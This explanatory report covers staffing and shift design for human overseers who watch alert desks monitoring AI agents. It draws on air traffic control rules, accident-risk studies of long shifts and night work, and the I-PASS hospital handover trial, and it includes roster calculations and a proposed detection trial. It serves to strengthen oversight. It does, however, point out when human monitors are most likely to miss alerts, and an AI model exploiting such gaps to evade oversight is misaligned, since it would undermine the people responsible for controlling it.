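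This is some of the best evidence for regular breaks at work, but injuries are an imperfect stand-in for missed signals. A worker can be injured because of tired muscles, a slip of the hand or a rush to finish before the break, none of which affects someone reading alerts on a screen. An overseer's miss, unlike an injury, may also go unnoticed. The direct tests of detection at airports and in breast screening had much less alarming results.

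Short breaks also improve how people feel more than how they perform. In 2022 Patricia Albulescu and colleagues combined experiments on breaks of up to ten minutes. The breaks increased energy by 0.36 standard deviations and reduced fatigue by 0.35. The estimated performance benefit of 0.16 was not statistically significant. Performance improved more when breaks were longer, and the benefit was clearer for routine tasks than for demanding ones.

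An employer could justify short breaks on these results just because staff feel better. Breaks may have to be longer than ten minutes to protect judgment in difficult work, which fits the British choice of 30 minutes. But the meta-analysis did not test 30-minute breaks, so it can't confirm that choice.

### Long shifts and successive nights

In 2006 Simon Folkard and David Lombardi combined studies of injuries and accidents to estimate how risk depends on the schedule.

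| Feature of the schedule | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| 10-hour shift, compared with 8 hours | 13% higher |
| 12-hour shift, compared with 8 hours | 28% higher |
| Night shift, compared with a morning shift | 28% higher |
| Second night in a row, compared with the first | 6% higher |
| Third night | 17% higher |
| Fourth night | 36% higher |

Two people who work the same number of hours a week can therefore face different risks. If the first night has a risk of 1, the average over four nights in a row is

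(1 + 1.06 + 1.17 + 1.36) ÷ 4 ≈ 1.15

and over two nights it is 1.03. Splitting a block of four nights into two blocks of two would cut the average risk by about 10 per cent, provided that people recover fully in between.

A limit on successive night shifts has to come with a minimum rest before and after them, as it does in Britain. Under the 2-2-1 schedule, controllers work only one night shift at a time, but they get so little rest beforehand that they arrive short of sleep.

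Folkard and Lombardi's estimates share the factory study's weakness of counting accidents rather than missed signals. They also pool different industries, and night staff often do different work with less supervision. Still, the figures for long shifts and nights are more plausible for overseers than the doubling between breaks, because laboratory tests show directly that lost sleep harms attention. These figures are a reason to question the 12-hour night shifts of some remote staff who assist driverless trucks.

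### What gets lost at a handover

More breaks mean more handovers, and each one risks losing information. The panel told the FAA that controllers build a mental picture of their traffic and revise it constantly. A colleague who takes over can see where the aircraft are, but may not know that one pilot has misheard two instructions or that the previous controller was about to turn another aircraft. Someone who takes over monitoring AI alerts could similarly miss that three minor alerts came from the same agent.

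Reviews of air traffic incidents have often found errors clustered soon after a controller takes over a post. This is partly because every spell at a post includes a first quarter-hour, but only the longest spells reach an eighth, so more errors would occur early even if the risk never changed. To find the risk in each quarter-hour, researchers have to divide the number of errors by the total time controllers spent working in it.

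One precaution is to have the two people work side by side for a while. British rules allow up to 15 minutes for a handover at the start of a shift without counting it as duty. American controllers on a midnight shift may not leave one person in charge of all the positions during at least the first 90 minutes. The panel thought the rule was meant to let them build a shared understanding before one took a break, but found no clear reason for choosing 90 minutes.

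The best evidence that employers can improve handovers comes from hospitals. I-PASS is a method for handing patients over to the next shift. The outgoing doctor states how ill each patient is, summarises the case, lists what still needs doing and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back. In 2014 Amy Starmer and colleagues reported the results of introducing I-PASS for trainee doctors on children's wards in nine hospitals.

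| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm that better care could have prevented | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The study covered 10,740 admissions. Errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable harm by 30 per cent. Unpreventable harm did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that staff had just started to record fewer problems. However, every hospital adopted the method, so there was no comparison group over the same period. Errors also did not fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals. The programme included training, observation and feedback, so the script alone may not achieve as much.

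Doctors spent about two and a half minutes handing over each patient, no longer than before. That is little time at a shift change, but it adds up if the person at a desk changes every half-hour. At this pace, handing over four open cases would take ten minutes, so twelve such handovers a day would take two hours, and 48 would take eight.

### A roster for one alert desk

Suppose an AI company wants someone to watch a single desk at all times. Automated monitors send alerts about AI agents to the desk, and the person there decides whether to stop an agent or call for help. The week has 168 hours, and each employee works an average of 34 hours a week once the company has allowed for leave. Without any cover for breaks, the desk needs

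168 ÷ 34 ≈ 4.9

people. If they work for two hours and then have 30 minutes off, each two hours at the desk takes up two and a half hours of paid time, so the company needs

168 × (2.5 ÷ 2) ÷ 34 ≈ 6.2

people. With 30 minutes on and 30 off, paid time is twice the time at the desk, and the answer is 9.9.

| Time at the desk | Time away | People needed | Handovers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 30 minutes | 6.2 | 12 |
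| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 6.2 | 24 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 9.9 | 24 |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 9.9 | 48 |

A company can shorten watches without hiring anyone if it shortens breaks in proportion, because the number of staff it needs depends only on the ratio of work to rest. It will have more handovers, since their number depends only on the length of the watch.

The factory study gives a rough idea of when that would be worthwhile. Suppose the risk of a miss rises evenly from 1 in the first half-hour to 2 in the fourth, and a break resets it. Two-hour watches then produce a daily total of

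12 × (1 + 1.33 + 1.67 + 2) = 72

and half-hour watches produce 48. But the half-hour watches also require 36 more handovers. They reduce the total only if each handover adds less than

(72 − 48) ÷ 36 ≈ 0.67

or two-thirds of the risk in a fresh half-hour. If detection hardly falls over two hours, as in breast screening, even a small loss at each handover makes the shorter watches worse.

That loss is small if people can settle each alert in a minute and then forget it, but 48 handovers a day would be hard to justify if they spend hours following what several agents are doing.

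### What the calculation leaves out

With two hours on and 30 minutes off, a desk needs an average of 1.25 people on duty at any moment, which is practical only if somebody nearby can cover the breaks. Five people on duty can cover four desks this way, which requires 6.2 employees per desk. A company with a single desk and nobody else in the building needs two people present all the time, which requires 9.9 employees, whatever length of watch it chooses.

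This is most likely to happen at night. Suppose colleagues can cover breaks during the day, but the company keeps two people on duty from 10 pm to 6 am so that neither is alone. It may also want a second opinion on hard cases, which might require another person for a tenth of daytime hours. Suppose too that staff are off sick for 5 per cent of their working hours. The UK Civil Aviation Authority gives a formula for the minimum number of controllers, but its worked examples also leave out sickness.

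| | 2 hours on, 30 minutes off | 30 minutes on, 30 off |
|---|---|---|
| Basic roster | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| With two people at night | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| With a second person for hard cases | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| With 5% sickness | 8.1 | 10.4 |

The second roster already has two people present at all times, so it already covers the first two additions. The difference between the rosters falls from 3.7 people to about 2.3. But if the second person helps with a hard case during their 30 minutes off, they lose their break. American controllers can also lose their breaks, because a supervisor may recall them when traffic increases.

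Staff can also do other work while away from the desk. In the half-hour pattern, they spend a combined 168 hours a week away from it. If they rested for ten minutes of each half-hour away and spent the other 20 writing up cases or training, they would do 112 hours of other work a week, the equivalent of 3.3 employees. Net of this work, the desk would take up the time of 6.6 people instead of 9.9. But each break would last only ten minutes, and breaks that short have no clear benefit for performance.

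Two people each night also means 14 night shifts a week. Split among eight employees, that is 1.75 each, so most of them would work a pair of nights nearly every week and then need more than two days off under the British rules. A company with staff in another time zone could avoid night shifts by having them cover those hours, but it would then depend on good handovers between teams that rarely meet. Fewer alerts would make either arrangement easier, though someone would still have to be on duty.

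### Where the roster rests on judgment

Of these choices, protecting sleep has the best support, both from laboratory tests and from controllers' own reports. A company could reasonably copy the British minimum of 12 hours between duties and the limit of two night shifts in a row. The exact numbers are a compromise, since no study has shown that 12 hours protects judgment and 11 does not.

The case for eight-hour shifts over 12-hour ones is moderately good, but it rests mainly on accident data. Twelve-hour shifts require only two shift changes a day instead of three, an advantage that accident rates alone don't show.

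Evidence from both laboratories and factories supports regular breaks. Whether watches should last one hour or two, and how long the breaks should be, are matters of judgment. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to rotate people who oversee AI agents, but the results from air traffic control don't establish how often. Two-hour watches are a sensible starting point when cases carry over from one person to the next, and one-hour watches when they don't. A handover script modelled on I-PASS costs little and worked in hospitals, though nobody has shown that it would work as well for alerts.

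The decision to have two people at night is also a judgment about safety and what the company owes someone working alone at three in the morning. The company can make that decision without proof that a person working alone misses more.

A company could use its own data to choose the length of the watch. It could randomly assign days to one-hour or two-hour watches, with the same ratio of work to rest, and plant a known problem among the alerts about once every two hours, or 12 times a day. Detecting a fall in the hit rate from 80 to 70 per cent would require about 290 tests under each arrangement, so the trial would last about seven weeks. The tests would continue through each handover, so the results would also include misses caused by handovers.
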